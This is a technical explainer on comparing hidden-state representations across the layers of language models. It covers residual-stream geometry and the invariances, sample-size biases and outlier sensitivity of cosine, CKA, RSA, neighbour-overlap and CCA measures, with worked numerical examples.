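# Similarity between the layers of a language model: finding where representations converge and where they change abruptly

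## What is being compared when two layers are called similar?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The text passes through a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest version of GPT-2 and more than ninety in some recent models. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every piece of the text. Anyone with access to the model's weights can record these numbers and compare them between layers or between sentences. From the first layer to the last, the comparisons often show fast change, then a long steady stretch, then change again. Researchers care about where the pattern shifts because the shifts might mark where a model computes an answer and where it turns that answer into a word.

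Whether two layers are similar depends first on what one compares. "Layer 20 is similar to layer 21" can mean several things, and the claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

### From text to prediction

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("photosynthesis" may become two or three). An embedding table turns each token into a vector, $h_0$, usually of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The layers then update this vector one after another. The hidden state $h_l$ is the vector at one token position after layer $l$.

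Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The feed-forward network, which many papers call the MLP, works on each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it, as Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write in slightly different symbols:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \text{attention}_l + \text{feedforward}_l$$

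Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses "residual stream state" for what other papers call a hidden state. Because every layer only adds to the vector, any hidden state is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the earlier parts. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) relies on this property. The vector also tends to grow longer with depth. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) gives this growth as the reason models need normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part receives it.

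After the last layer $L$ the model normalises once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. This yields one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

Neighbouring layers are similar by default because each layer adds its output to the stream. $h_{20}$ and $h_{21}$ share the embedding and the outputs of twenty layers, and differ by the output of one layer. How similar they are depends on the size and direction of that update. Lombardo and colleagues found that updates were roughly at right angles to the stream at all depths in eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families. At a right angle, an update one tenth as long as the stream turns it by about 6 degrees, and an update of equal length turns it by 45 degrees. A turn of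 84 degrees would take an update almost ten times as long as the stream, or one that cancels much of it. A layer that turns the vector by nearly a right angle is therefore doing something unusual, though not necessarily something related to meaning.

### Three comparisons that share a name

The simplest comparison follows one input through two layers. For the prompt "The capital of France is", we can measure the angle between the vector at "is" after layer 10 and the vector at the same position after layer 11. This angle measures how far layer 11 turned the vector. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) uses this measure and reports small angles through most of the middle layers and angles close to 90 degrees at the first and last layers.

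One can instead hold the layer fixed and compare two inputs. In *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, dnhkng wrote one sentence on each of eight topics in each of eight languages, 64 sentences in all, and computed the similarity of every pair at every layer. One such pair is the English and Chinese sentences about photosynthesis. Their similarity at layer 20 measures how alike the model's representations of them are at that depth, but the value is hard to interpret alone because hidden states at one layer may all resemble one another. It has to be compared with the values for other pairs. In this study, 224 pairs shared a topic but not a language, another 224 shared a language but not a topic, and 1,568 shared neither. If the photosynthesis pair scores 0.9, and the English photosynthesis sentence also scores 0.9 against an Arabic sentence about poetry, the first score is not evidence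 of shared meaning.

The remaining comparison is between how two layers arrange a whole set of inputs. For example, if "dog" is nearer to "puppy" than to "tax return" at layer 5, we can check whether it still is at layer 25. Bau Lab's *Evolution of LLM Stages* describes the standard procedure, representational similarity analysis, which records a vector for each sentence in a set at every layer, then builds a table for each layer of the similarities between all pairs of sentences. Two layers are similar in this sense if their tables are similar. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations* (2025) instead measures how much two layers agree on each input's nearest neighbours. Both methods use only relations within a layer, so the two layers can have vectors of different lengths or even belong to different models. The 2025 paper compares layers across 24 open-weight models with 1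 to 70 billion parameters.

These comparisons can disagree completely. For example, suppose three inputs have the two-dimensional hidden states $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a layer rotates them by 90 degrees to $(0, 1)$, $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Each input's new state is orthogonal to its old one, but the angle between any two inputs and the arrangement of the whole set stay the same.

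Conversely, each input's vector can keep nearly the same direction while its nearest neighbour changes. Suppose three inputs are at $(10, 1)$, $(10, 0.9)$ and $(10, -1)$, and the layer moves only the middle one, to $(10, -0.9)$. The cosine similarity between its old and new vectors is 0.98 (cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way), but its nearest neighbour changes from the first input to the third. Comparing each input only with itself misses this change because the large shared coordinate keeps the cosine high. Real hidden states often have large shared components too, so the same problem could arise in a real model.

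Some papers compare things other than hidden states. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, apply a similarity score only to what attention and the feed-forward network add to the stream, so the default similarity of neighbouring layers in the stream does not affect their scores. Lombardo and colleagues train a lens for each layer, a map that predicts the model's output from an intermediate hidden state, and compare the directions that neighbouring lenses correct most strongly. Their profile describes where information about the next token is, and it could stay nearly the same while the hidden states as a whole change a good deal. Other measures do not compare layers at all. The number of directions in which a set of hidden states varies, for example, gives one value per layer. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry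 in Large Language Models*, distinguish such set-level measures from pairwise ones. A jump in a plot of a set-level measure does not necessarily mean that layers have become dissimilar.

### Which token stands for the sentence?

A sentence of twelve tokens has twelve hidden states at every layer, but comparing sentences usually requires one vector per sentence. Most studies use the hidden state at the last token or the average over all tokens.

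The choice matters more because attention in these models covers only the current position and earlier ones, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. Later words therefore cannot affect a hidden state. At every layer, the state at "good" in "The film was good, said nobody" is the same as it would be in a rave review with the same opening. Only the last positions can reflect the reversal, so an average over tokens consists mostly of states from before it.

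Using the last token avoids this problem but introduces two others. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final hidden state, so in late layers that state may carry more information about the next word than about the sentence. Two paraphrases can differ there just because their likely continuations differ. In the earliest layers, the state mostly reflects which token comes last. If two sentences both end in a full stop, their last-token states are identical at $h_0$ whatever the sentences mean, apart from any position information the model adds at that point. In dnhkng's set, the English, French and Russian sentences end in the same full stop, while the Chinese, Japanese and Hindi ones end in other characters, so last-token states would start out more similar for some language pairs than for others, regardless of content.

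Haim and McNamee found that measuring at a different token position changed the shape of the layer-by-layer profile, even with the same models and passages. They used sets of a thousand Wikipedia passages, each cut to end in a full stop, and compared the final token, which was identical in all passages, with the fourth token from the end, which varied. At each layer they computed a participation ratio, which measures how many directions the variation among hidden states spreads over. For the final token, the ratio rose and fell within the early layers and then levelled off, while for the fourth token from the end the curve was broader and often had several peaks.

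A second experiment by the same researchers suggests why. They used prompts with simple calendar sums, such as "four months from March is", and shifted the hidden state at one position towards that of a different month. Shifting the state at the starting month affected the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while shifting it at the last token did so mainly in the final third. The information the answer depends on seems to move from one position to another through the layers, and a last-token profile captures only its arrival at the last token.

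Neither last tokens nor averages over tokens are the right choice for every purpose. A study that finds a jump at layer 30 using last tokens does not contradict one that finds no jump using averages.

### Boundaries, convergence points and breakout points

Similarity values plotted against depth form a similarity profile. A similarity matrix holds the values for every pair of layers, and a run of mutually similar layers appears in it as a square block along the diagonal. A boundary is a depth at which the values in the profile or matrix shift to a different level, abruptly or gradually. What a boundary means depends on what is being compared. In a profile that follows single inputs from layer to layer, it is a depth at which the vectors start to change faster or slower. In a profile that compares different inputs at the same layer, it is a depth at which their vectors become more or less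 similar to each other. The rotating layer in the example above would produce the first kind of boundary but not the second.

The convergence point is the layer at which inputs with the same meaning but different form, such as translations, come to have similar hidden states that remain similar in the layers that follow. The breakout point is the later layer at which those states separate again. These are working descriptions, and neither boundary has an agreed formal definition. To compute them, a researcher must choose a similarity threshold, which other pairs to compare against, how many consecutive layers the criterion must hold for, and whether it applies to the average over pairs or to every pair.

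The word "point" also implies more precision than the data usually support. For the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, dnhkng assigns layers 0 to 5 to the first stretch and roughly layers 10 to 45 to the second, leaving the layers in between unassigned. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) gives exact boundaries, but it uses a formula that places them at one quarter and three quarters of the depth in every model, so they help organise the plot but are not evidence of where the change occurs.

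The names for the stretches of layers are used inconsistently. For dnhkng, the early layers "encode" words into an internal representation and the late layers "decode" it back into words. Others say that the early layers decode tokens into meaning and the late layers encode the meaning as tokens again. Both usages make sense, but a reader who confuses them will get a paper's conclusions backwards, so "early", "middle" and "late" are safer terms. "Convergence" is also easy to misread, since Lombardo and colleagues call the last of their three stretches "Focal Convergence", meaning that the model settles on one next token. That stretch is close to where a breakout point would lie, if there is one.

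### What "phase transition" means across depth

In physics, boiling is an example of a phase transition. Water's density falls slowly as it warms, then drops all at once at the boiling point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises the textbook scheme, in which an order parameter (a large-scale quantity that describes the state of the system) changes abruptly as a control parameter such as temperature crosses a threshold. The order parameter jumps in a first-order transition, while in a second-order transition it rises smoothly from zero and the fluctuations around it grow without limit.

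Physicists also have a stricter definition, which places the transition where the free energy, the function from which a system's thermal properties follow, stops being smooth. In standard statistical mechanics, this happens only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Real systems are finite, so philosophers of physics disagree about the limit's role. *Becoming large, becoming infinite* (2021) argues that large finite systems represent transitions correctly, as singularities in the making. Continuous transitions also have characteristic critical exponents, the powers in the power laws that quantities follow near the threshold. Very different materials appear to share the same exponents.

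Studies of depth borrow from physics the idea of an abrupt change in a measured quantity, with layer number in place of temperature. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, use "phase transition" for a change about halfway through the network, where hidden states begin to line up with the vocabulary. Haim and McNamee mark a "phase-change point" at roughly two thirds of the depth, and Doimo, Serra and colleagues report a "sharp transition" in the middle of the network. "Phase" alone often just means a stretch of layers, as in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), which identifies the phase by a peak in one measured quantity.

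None of this establishes a phase transition in the physicist's sense. That would take evidence of a critical exponent, or that the change grows sharper towards some limit as models get deeper, and neither Lad and colleagues nor Haim and McNamee offer either. The analogy is also loose because heating water changes the conditions but not the substance, whereas each layer has its own weights, so going from layer 20 to layer 21 changes the system itself. Lad and colleagues also call the boundaries between their stages fuzzy and allow that several stages may run at once, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the term.

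Abrupt changes during training, which happen as the weights change over many training steps, are a separate subject from abrupt changes across depth, which happen within one pass through a finished model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* studies changes during training. Diehl Martinez and colleagues also use "convergence" in the training sense, since they compare each layer with the same layer at the end of training.

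## Which similarity measures are used, and what does each ignore?

A similarity measure turns two sets of hidden states into one number, so it discards most of the information in them. Each measure ignores certain changes to the hidden states, called its invariances, which leave the score the same. If a layer makes only such changes, the similarity profile stays flat there.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) sorts measures by whether their scores change under three kinds of transformation. An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects the whole set of states and keeps every length and distance. Isotropic scaling multiplies all the states by one number. An invertible linear transformation can also stretch some directions more than others, but it cannot flatten any direction completely.

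In the formulas below, the matrix $X$ holds the hidden states of $n$ inputs at one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each of the $p$ coordinates. The matrix $Y$ holds the hidden states of the same inputs at another layer.

### Cosine similarity and angular distance

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by direction alone:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for opposite ones. To compare two layers, researchers compute it between each input's old and new state and average over the inputs. The measure divides by the vectors' lengths, so it ignores their growth with depth. Rotating one layer's states changes the cosine. So does adding the same vector to every state, which is why some studies first subtract the layer's average.

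Angular distance converts the cosine back into an angle, as a fraction of a half turn:

$$d(x, y) = \frac{\arccos(\cos(x, y))}{\pi}$$

Angular distance is the angle between two vectors divided by 180 degrees, so it is 0 for identical directions, 0.5 for a right angle and 1 for opposite directions. It ranks pairs of vectors exactly as cosine does, in reverse, but shows small angles more clearly. A turn of 6 degrees lowers the cosine to 0.995 and a turn of 12 degrees lowers it to 0.978, so both look like almost no change on a plot from 0 to 1, while the angular distance doubles from 0.033 to 0.067. Angular distance is therefore convenient for the middle layers, where the angles are small, and studies that remove layers often use it to choose which ones to remove.

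### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the arrangement of the whole set of inputs. It first centres each column of $X$ and $Y$, so that every coordinate averages zero over the inputs. It then builds a table for each layer, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, that holds the dot product of every pair of inputs. The score is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors. Kornblith and colleagues show that an equivalent formula avoids the tables:

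$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating a layer's states does not change CKA, because rotation preserves their dot products. Scaling all the states by the same factor does not change it either, because the factor cancels with the denominator, and adding the same vector to every state has no effect because centring removes it. Stretching the states more in some directions than in others does change CKA.

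This is linear CKA, the version most papers use. Other versions replace the dot product with another similarity function, usually the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which falls towards zero as two inputs move apart. Its bandwidth sets how fast it falls, and a narrow bandwidth makes the score depend mostly on close neighbours.

### Representational similarity analysis

The tables of representational similarity analysis (RSA) usually hold the distances $D_X$ and $D_Y$ between pairs of inputs. In *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026), the score is the Pearson correlation of the two tables, each flattened into a list:

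$$\text{RSA}(X, Y) = \text{corr}\big(D_X(i, j), \; D_Y(i, j)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i < j$$

Sources disagree about whether rotation affects RSA. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, describe it as sensitive to rotation, while *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) calls it invariant to orthogonal transformations. The answer depends on which distance RSA uses to compare inputs, so readers can't tell whether a score ignores rotation unless the paper names the distance. Rotation doesn't change Euclidean distances or cosines, but it can change the correlation between two inputs, because correlation subtracts from each vector the average of its own coordinates, and rotation can change that average. For example, the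 vectors $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ have a correlation of −1. After a rotation by 45 degrees they are about $(0.7, 2.1)$ and $(-0.7, 2.1)$, and their correlation is +1, while their cosine is still 0.8.

### Overlap of nearest neighbours

For each input $i$, this measure lists the $k$ nearest other inputs at each layer, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and counts how many appear in both lists:

$$\text{overlap}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

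*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measure compares which inputs are neighbours and ignores how far away they are. With Euclidean distances, it doesn't change when the whole set is rotated, scaled uniformly or shifted. It also ignores many changes that alter every distance. If each sentence's $k$ nearest neighbours are already in its own language, a layer can push all the French sentences far away from all the English ones and the overlap can stay at 1.

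The overlap also depends on $k$. With a small $k$, it reflects only the closest relations, and if $k$ covers every other input, it is 1 for any two layers.

### The canonical-correlation family

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the coordinates of $X$ and the weighted sum of the coordinates of $Y$ that correlate most strongly over the inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$. CCA then finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The summary score is the mean of the $\rho_i$ or of their squares. Because the weights can take any values, applying any invertible linear transformation to either layer leaves the score the same.

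Two variants of CCA try to reduce the influence of minor directions. SVCCA keeps only the principal components that account for a fixed share of the variance, often 99%, and runs CCA on those. PWCCA takes a weighted mean of the correlations. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) describes the weights as reflecting the information each direction explains.

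Kornblith and colleagues proved that full invariance to invertible linear transformations makes a measure useless when inputs are few. Suppose $n$ is no larger than $p$, and no input's state is a weighted sum of the other inputs' states, at either layer. Then one can add $p - n$ further rows to $X$ and to $Y$ to make two square invertible matrices, $X'$ and $Y'$. The matrix $A = X'^{-1} Y'$ is invertible and turns $X'$ into $Y'$, so it also turns $X$ into $Y$. For any measure $s$ with this invariance and any third set of states $Z$,

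$$s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)$$

Setting $Z = Y$ gives $s(X, Y) = s(Y, Y)$, so every layer matches every other layer as well as it matches itself. The argument still holds if the columns are centred, but with one fewer dimension. With dnhkng's 64 sentences and hidden states of several thousand coordinates, CCA would give a perfect score to any two layers, or to a layer and a table of random numbers.

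The problem shrinks only gradually as the number of inputs grows past the number of dimensions. For unrelated random data with $n$ inputs and $p$ dimensions, the mean squared canonical correlation is about $p/(n-1)$, which is still 0.41 for 10,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions. SVCCA can fall outside the theorem if it keeps far fewer components than there are inputs.

Kornblith and colleagues have a second objection, which applies however many inputs there are. CCA treats a direction that carries most of the variance and a direction that carries almost none as equally important. They rewrite both scores in terms of the principal directions of the two layers, $u_i$ and $v_j$, and the variances along them, $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$. When both layers have $p$ coordinates and more inputs than that:

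$$\text{CCA} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j} (u_i \cdot v_j)^2 \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \mu_j (u_i \cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} \sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

CKA is a version of CCA that weights each direction by its variance. The weighting makes it less sensitive to noise in low-variance directions, but also to small changes that matter. If a layer writes the answer to a question into a direction with 1% of the variance, the CKA profile will barely change.

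### A worked example

Suppose layer A places four inputs at $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, and let these points be the rows of a matrix $X$. Each column of $X$ already averages zero, and $X^\top X$ has 2 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere.

If the next layer rotates the points by 90 degrees, the cosine between each input's representations in the two layers is 0, as in the earlier rotation example. The rotation doesn't change the dot products between inputs, so CKA is 1.

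Now let the next layer stretch the first coordinate by 3 instead. The points become $(3, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(-3, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$. Each still points the way it did, so every same-input cosine is 1. For CKA, $Y^\top X$ has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and $Y^\top Y$ has 18 and 2:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{6^2 + 2^2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \, \sqrt{18^2 + 2^2}} = \frac{40}{51.2} \approx 0.78$$

The other measures give different answers again:

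| Measure | After the rotation | After the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Same-input cosine | 0 | 1 |
| Angular distance (0 means no change) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | 1 | 0.32 |
| RSA with cosines | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 2$ | 1 | 0.75 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 1 |

A boundary that appears in one measure may not appear in another. For example, a layer that stretches the representations would lower CKA but leave cosine similarity flat, and neither a stretch nor a rotation would change CCA.

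No single choice of what to ignore is correct in general. Rotating a layer's states preserves how the inputs relate to one another, so it makes sense to ignore rotation when asking what the layer represents. But later layers and the unembedding depend on particular directions, so rotating a state away from those directions changes its effect on the output unless the later weights compensate.

### When cosine and CKA agree

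In practice, CKA and the average same-input cosine can agree closely. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) trained DeiT-S from scratch on CIFAR-10 (60,000 images in 10 classes) and ImageNet-1K (1.2 million images in 1,000 classes). DeiT-S is a transformer that classifies images, with 12 layers and 384 coordinates per state. They compared every layer with the last one using CKA and the cosine (after subtracting each layer's mean state). The two curves followed the same trend on both datasets, but the paper shows this only in plots, with no coefficient for the agreement.

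Their explanation is that each layer adds to the existing vector, which leaves little room for rotation. To test this, they trained attention-free nine-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with and without these additive connections. CKA and cosine agreed in the network with the connections, but in the network without them, CKA diverged from both cosine and the accuracy of predictions read from each layer.

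This fits the worked example, since a layer that makes small updates cannot turn a vector by 90 degrees. But nothing in the architecture prevents a layer from stretching some directions more than others. The agreement in DeiT-S suggests only that uneven stretching was modest in that model.

It is less clear whether the result carries over to language models. Jiang and colleagues also ran experiments on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3, but those concerned predictions from intermediate layers and did not compare cosine with CKA. The two measures are most likely to disagree at the first and last layers, where *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* found the largest turns. Cosine is probably a fair substitute for CKA in the middle layers but a poor one at the first and last, which limits its use for finding boundaries.

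Jiang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect similarity to the last layer to rise steadily with depth. They assume that each state moves in equal steps along a straight line from its first position to its last. This assumption does not match the usual profile of language models, in which the state's direction changes fastest at the ends. If the first and last states were equally long and at right angles, a straight path would change the direction about twice as fast halfway through as at either end.

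### Few inputs make CKA too high

Kornblith's theorem doesn't apply to CKA, but CKA has its own sample-size problem. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the table of dot products has large values on its diagonal, where each input is paired with itself, and small values everywhere else. Two such tables are similar even if the layers have nothing in common.

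Murphy and colleagues give an approximation for the resulting score. For two unrelated random layers of the same width it simplifies to

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{p}{p + n + 1}$$

For random hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, the expected CKA score is 0.98 with 64 inputs, 0.80 with 1,000, 0.29 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. Real hidden states vary in far fewer independent directions, so their bias should be smaller. The bias may also differ between layers, because the number of directions changes with depth and more directions should mean a larger bias. A CKA profile from a few hundred sentences could therefore show a boundary between layers that is partly due to the sample size.

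The unbiased estimator sets the diagonal to zero, so that an input's similarity with itself no longer counts, and corrects the centring to match. For a table with entries $a_{ij}$ and a zero diagonal, the corrected entry for $i \neq j$ is

$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = a_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} a_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k} a_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l} a_{kl}$$

The score is again the cosine between the two corrected tables. It can now range from −1 to 1, and unrelated layers score about 0 on average.

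Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and debiased CKA on random matrices with 1,024 rows. They kept one matrix at 1,024 columns and widened the other from 10 columns to 250,000. Ordinary CKA rose as the second matrix widened, while the debiased score stayed near zero. They then compared two image-recognition networks with brain scans of people who had looked at the same 720 pictures. Shuffling the scans, so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one, barely lowered ordinary CKA but reduced the debiased score to zero.

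The same shuffle works as a control for comparisons between layers. If shuffling the rows of one layer hardly lowers the score between layers 10 and 30, that score is weak evidence about how the two layers represent particular inputs.

Memory limits how many inputs a study can use. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) works around this by computing CKA in small batches with the unbiased estimator. In the image models that *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) examined, linear CKA was stable across 500 random subsets of 10,000 images. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel varied slightly more than linear CKA, even with 30,000 images.

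### A few inputs can decide the score

CKA's weighting by variance also makes it sensitive to outliers. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered what happens when part of a set of states stays in place and the rest moves a distance $c$ in one direction. Let $S$ be the part that stays and $\rho$ its share of the inputs. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original set and the altered one approaches

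$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\|\text{mean of } S\|^2}{\text{mean squared length of all states}} \cdot \sqrt{D}$$

where $D$ is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions in which the original states vary. A single outlier is a special case, because after centring it makes no difference whether one point moves away from the others or the others move away from it.

In the worked example, as $(1, 0)$ moves far out along its own axis, the similarity approaches $\frac{1}{3} \times 1 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.47$, although the other three states have not moved and the cosine between each input's old and new states is still 1. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical length, the limit is about 0.001.

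A shift does not have to be extreme to lower CKA sharply if it involves many inputs. Davari and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and slid one cube away from the other. Every point kept its position relative to the rest of its own cube, but linear CKA soon fell below 0.2. In an image classifier, they moved the states of one class in a direction that kept the classes as separable as before. CKA fell to nearly zero, although one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving the state of a single image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA drastically, but it had to move much farther.

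Outliers can also raise the score. If the same input lies far from the others at two layers, it dominates both tables of dot products, and CKA approaches 1 regardless of the other inputs. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the large blocks in the similarity matrices of some image networks to a few dominant images. The edges of these blocks look like boundaries between stages, but the blocks describe only those few inputs.

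Davari and colleagues retrained an image network to keep its outputs while its CKA matrix took on shapes they chose, including a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword. Accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, against 85.9% for the original. A network trained to make all its layers look alike under CKA reached 85.5%. These networks are artificial, and Davari and colleagues say that the changes they studied may never arise in many applications. But the experiment shows that one cannot infer what a network does from its CKA matrix alone. They recommend using several measures and stating which notion of similarity each one captures.

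### What comparative tests have found

Kornblith and colleagues proposed testing similarity measures on a problem with a known answer. If two networks have the same design but were trained from different random starting weights, each layer of one should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other. With ten small image networks, linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 11.1% for PWCCA, and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the other canonical-correlation scores.

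This result did much to make CKA popular, but the same paper has a less often quoted test on transformers. It compared ten translation encoders, each with 12 sublayers, using 75,804 tokens, many more than the number of dimensions. All the measures did far better than chance. On the state after each addition to the residual stream, the closest equivalent to a hidden state, linear CKA found the right sublayer 73.6% of the time, mean squared canonical correlation 95.2%, and CKA with a medium RBF bandwidth 98.1%. Linear CKA's advantage over CCA thus does not carry over to transformers when inputs are plentiful.

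CCA still missed a checkerboard pattern in those encoders, in which sublayers of the same type, attention or feed-forward, resembled one another more than they resembled sublayers of the other type. CKA showed this pattern after the model rescaled every coordinate separately, just before each sublayer. CCA could not show it because such rescaling does not change its scores.

More recent tests have not identified a single best measure. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) compared new measures with 24 existing ones on ReSi, a benchmark of 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. One group of tests checks whether networks that a measure scores as similar also make similar predictions. In these tests, rank correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.52 for CKA and from −0.33 to 0.11 for PWCCA, depending on the setting. The paper calls performance "very task-dependent". ReSi compares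 separate networks, so a measure that does well on it may not locate a change between layers of one model. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the common measures are poorly suited to strongly curved arrangements of states, and that recording only some of a layer's coordinates distorts both SVCCA and CKA.

For the layers of a single language model, a reasonable minimum is one measure that tracks each input separately, such as angular distance, and one that compares the arrangement of the whole set of inputs, such as debiased CKA. If only the per-input measure changes at a given depth, the layer has probably rotated or shifted the states. If only the whole-set measure changes, uneven stretching or a few outlying inputs are more likely causes. The table gives the rough number of operations each measure needs for one pair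 of layers.

| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Rescaling of any single vector | $np$ | Following each input from layer to layer |
| Angular distance | Rescaling of any single vector | $np$ | Comparing small turns in the middle layers |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, isotropic scaling, a shift of the whole set | $np^2$ or $n^2p$, whichever is less | Similarity matrices, with the unbiased estimator and a check for outliers |
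| RSA | Rotation, with Euclidean distances or cosines; rescaling of single vectors, with cosines or correlations | $n^2p$ | Small sets of inputs chosen to test particular relations |
| Neighbour overlap | Rotation, isotropic scaling, a shift of the whole set, and any change that keeps the same $k$ neighbours | $n^2p$ | Local structure, when distances between clusters do not matter |
| CCA | Any invertible linear transformation and a shift of the whole set | $np^2 + p^3$ | Testing for shared linear information, with many more inputs than dimensions |

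## When is a high similarity or a sudden jump an artefact?

A similarity profile can rise, level off or jump without any change in what the model represents. The measurement is correct in such cases, but it doesn't mean that one stage of processing has ended and another has begun. Many of these artefacts arise because layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, or because a few activations are very large for nearly every input.

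### How adding to the stream raises similarity

Let $x$ be the hidden state before a layer and $s$ the update that the layer adds. The cosine between the old and new states depends on two quantities: the relative length of the update, $r = \|s\|/\|x\|$, and the angle $\varphi$ between the update and the stream. The dot product of $x$ and $x+s$ is $\|x\|^2 + \|x\|\|s\|\cos\varphi$, and the squared length of $x+s$ is $\|x\|^2 + \|s\|^2 + 2\|x\|\|s\|\cos\varphi$. Dividing through by $\|x\|^2$ gives the exact formula that Nicolini (2026), in *The hidden graphs behind residual connections*, uses to explain the flat middle of similarity matrices:

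$$\cos(x, x+s) = \frac{1 + r\cos\varphi}{\sqrt{1 + r^2 + 2r\cos\varphi}}$$

For small $r$ this is approximately

$$1 - \cos(x, x+s) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^2 \sin^2\varphi$$

Halving the length of a small update therefore cuts the loss of similarity to a quarter. The part of the update parallel to the stream mostly changes the stream's length, which does not affect the cosine. If $r$ is very large, the cosine approaches $\cos\varphi$, because the new state points in almost the same direction as the update.

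Suppose a model has 40 layers, and each adds an update at right angles to the residual stream and 0.3 times as long as the stream was at the start. The squared length of the stream grows by 0.09 per layer, from 1 to 4.6. The first layer turns the state by 17 degrees and the last by only 8, so the similarity of neighbouring layers rises from 0.958 to 0.990, although every update is the same size. A researcher who calls layers stable once their similarity passes 0.98 would find a boundary at the 15th layer, even though its update is no different in size from the others. The small turns also add up, so the similarity between the first and last states is only 0.47, while neighbouring states all score above 0.95.

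Streams in real models do grow with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that the sum of $L$ independent updates of unit length has an expected squared length of $L$, so the stream's length grows roughly as $\sqrt{L}$. Only updates that keep pointing against the stream could offset this growth, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that this is unlikely in a space with many dimensions. Training could compensate for the growth by giving later layers larger weights, but *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that most models are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which discourages this.

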